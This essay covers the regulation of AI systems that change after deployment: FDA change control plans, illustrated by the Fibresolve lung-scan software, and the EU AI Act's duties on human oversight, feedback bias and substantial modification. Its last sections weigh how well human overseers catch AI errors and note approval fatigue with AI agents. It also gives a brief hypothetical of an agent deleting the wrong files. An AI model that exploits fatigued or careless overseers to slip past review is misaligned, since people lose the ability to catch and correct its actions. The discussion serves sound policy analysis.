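In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a company make changes to a device that would otherwise need a new application, if the changes follow a plan the FDA has already authorised. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, explains what a plan for a device that uses AI should contain. This guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

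A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and its expected effect on performance.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

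One hypothetical example in the guidance is hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The software's plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of unstable patients it detects stays within a fixed margin of the original model's share. Suppose the original detects 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. A new version that halves the false alarms but detects only 87% fails, because the margin is a constraint that fewer false alarms can't offset.

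In another scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to add prediction to the device's approved uses, because the plan contains no test for it and changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use.

The guidance covers undoing a change in less detail. The last question in a long appendix of example questions is whether the company will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". The guidance does not require a rollback plan.

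Section 515C offers some protection against small losses that build up over many versions. Companies often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has separately cleared an updated version, the company can use that version for the comparison.

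### Central updates and local adaptation

A plan should state whether the company will make the same change on every device or adapt devices separately, for example to a particular hospital or patient. It should also state whether software will make the changes automatically or people will review them first.

A central update gives the company one new version to test and, if necessary, withdraw, but it can make the device worse in a few hospitals while improving it on average. Local adaptation can avoid this, but there is less data on each local version. Suppose 200 hospitals each have 30 test patients, and the software gives good advice for 80% of them. The company could estimate that rate to within about 1 percentage point from all 6,000 patients, but only to within about 14 points from one hospital's 30. A hospital might therefore be unable to tell if its local version were 10 points worse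 than the original.

Automatic changes are even harder to assess in advance. The FDA is willing to consider them and suggests that companies limit how far an automatic update can go, but *AEGIS* reports that companies generally lock AI devices after authorisation. An insulin pump that re-estimates its user's response to insulin by a fixed formula is easier to approve than one with a model that retrains itself, because the manufacturer can test the formula over its whole range before selling the pump.

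### A planned change to lung-scan software

Fibresolve, made by the US company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs. It only advises doctors, so it is not a closed-loop device, but its public record shows how a planned change works.

In its original review, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA found a "small probable benefit" and disagreed with how the company's study defined success. The test scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so the results might not hold for modern equipment. The FDA also required a further study after the device went on sale.

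The FDA cleared a change control plan for Fibresolve on 7 November 2025. Under the plan, its maker, Imvaria, may change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs such as age and lung function while keeping the CT scan as an input. Each new version must be "non-inferior", meaning any loss of performance stays within a set margin.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe the second version. It adds a neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If this information is missing, the software falls back on the first version. The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study:

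| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF correctly flagged (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The margin allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points, and the second version passed easily. Its 3.6-point gain in flagging IPF could be chance, since the uncertainty range ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The margin was generous enough that replacing the second version with the first would also have passed, despite a loss of 3.6 points and a worst plausible loss of 9.1.

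The software could therefore lose a little accuracy with each update, especially as the FDA's summary of the plan mentions comparison with "the prior version". Fixed minimums limit this loss because they stay the same when the software is updated. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested the software against two such minimums, flagging more than 30% of patients with IPF and correctly leaving more than 80% of the others unflagged.

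Reusing the same 300 patients made the comparison more precise, because both versions were tested on identical cases, but it could not resolve the FDA's original doubt about modern scanners. A company that tried many candidate versions on the same patients would also tend to pick one that happened to perform well on those patients, though there is no sign that Imvaria did this.

### How companies use the plans

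Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that public information about the plans included all four items the researchers looked for in only 72% of cases: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users.

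The use of predetermined change control plans is growing in radiology, where 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026 were cleared in 2025. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that most planned changes involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or how far performance would have to decline to trigger retraining. The companies may have given the FDA these details privately, but hospitals that rely on the summaries cannot check whether they did.

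Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and suspect that unidentified barriers explain it. One likely barrier is that a company has to know, before it applies, what it will want to change. Many companies may also not need a plan, because minor changes never required a new application.

Generative AI makes changes harder to predict, particularly when a device relies on another company's model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which invites comments and does not set policy. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own, and that devices with more autonomy will face closer scrutiny.

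### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many sectors besides medicine. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A trained policy frozen before installation also counts, because of the word "may". A controller that only follows rules written by people generally does not count, even if it adjusts its own settings, so the X-15's adaptive controller would probably have fallen outside the definition.

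The duties on oversight and continued learning apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in many products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list does not include social media feeds, which come under the Digital Services Act. Software for cooling a data centre would probably count as high-risk only if it served as a safety component.

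Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
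- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The requirement of a safe state matters because stopping can itself be dangerous, as it would be for someone who depends on an insulin pump. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Reversing an output does not undo what the system has learned, and Article 14 does not expressly require a way to undo that learning.

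Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a bank's software wrongly predicts that people from one district will not repay their loans. The bank refuses them, so it never collects the repayment records that would prove the prediction wrong, and retraining preserves the mistake. To get better data, the bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants the software would reject, much as BCOOLER, the cooling software in the earlier trial, sometimes tried settings with uncertain results. The bank would lose money on some of these loans.

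Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The FDA takes a similar approach but reviews every plan itself. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the Act lets providers carry out the assessment internally, so they can assess their own plans.

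*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be, and that its concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules. A change that needs no new assessment under the Act could therefore still need one under the device rules. A proposed reform would introduce change control plans into the device rules too.

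### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on new dates.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the delay |
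|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

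In December 2026, the bans, the duties for general-purpose models and the duty to disclose AI apply, but Articles 14, 15 and 43 do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. Even under the original timetable, those articles would not yet apply to medical devices.

Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore don't have to redesign old products immediately, but they also have a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if an update would make it safer.

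### Does a human overseer work as the law assumes?

Article 14 relies on a person to recognise a wrong output and act on that judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the right rating 20% of the time, and even the most experienced did so only 46% of the time.

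A reviewer who overrules the system can make its decisions worse overall. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 8 of the 10 but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions, which adds about 20 new errors. The total rises from 10 to about 22. Whether a reviewer helps depends on how accurate the system is and which decisions the reviewer changes, so studying the system alone is not enough to tell.

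In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a legal argument that regulators should treat the person and the machine as one system, including its interface, the operator's workload and the organisation around them. Policymakers often add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness, as if the strengths of the two would simply combine. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulation has successfully treated the two as one system, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

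They also want laws to specify the person's role, which may be to correct errors, take over in an emergency, slow decisions down, accept responsibility, or treat someone affected by a decision with respect. These roles can conflict. For example, a person who is there to slow a process down needs time to deliberate, which isn't available when they have to take over in an emergency.

AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, make oversight more demanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee agents gradually lose the skills the job requires. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. After approving many routine requests, people stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts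 too, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if a company trains an agent on its users' approvals, careless approvals can reinforce behaviour that a careful reviewer would have stopped. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from older kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own work. The evidence for approval fatigue is more direct than the evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill.

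### The case for keeping the overseer

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it addresses automation bias and requires a design that makes oversight possible, as well as a person to oversee the system. The Act also imposes duties on accuracy, record-keeping and risk management. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act regulates more of the system than its critics sometimes acknowledge, although it gives little guidance on how many decisions one person can review in a day.

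They can also argue that an overseer is useful without catching every mistake. A wrong rating on a mammogram is hard to see, but an operator may easily notice that a plant is overheating or that an agent is deleting the wrong files. The power to stop a system is useful as long as someone notices such failures in time. An overseer also gives people affected by a decision somebody to appeal to, which greater accuracy would not.

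Poor oversight may be a reason to improve the overseer's job rather than abolish it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend designing interfaces that make users pause at important decisions, rotating overseers before they tire, and having them regularly practice the underlying skill. Manheim and Homewood accept that a person in the loop can exercise real control, but only if the designers intended it and can give a substantive argument that it works.

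This defence is stronger for the power to stop a system than for the review of individual outputs. A company that relies on review to catch errors could test it by inserting known errors and counting how many the overseers find. Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The results would show whether a particular person, using a particular interface under a particular workload, catches enough mistakes, which is close to what Crootof and colleagues ask regulators to examine. Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for asserting without evidence that oversight is effective and for leaving standards bodies to define it. Those bodies could require such a test before Article 14 takes effect.
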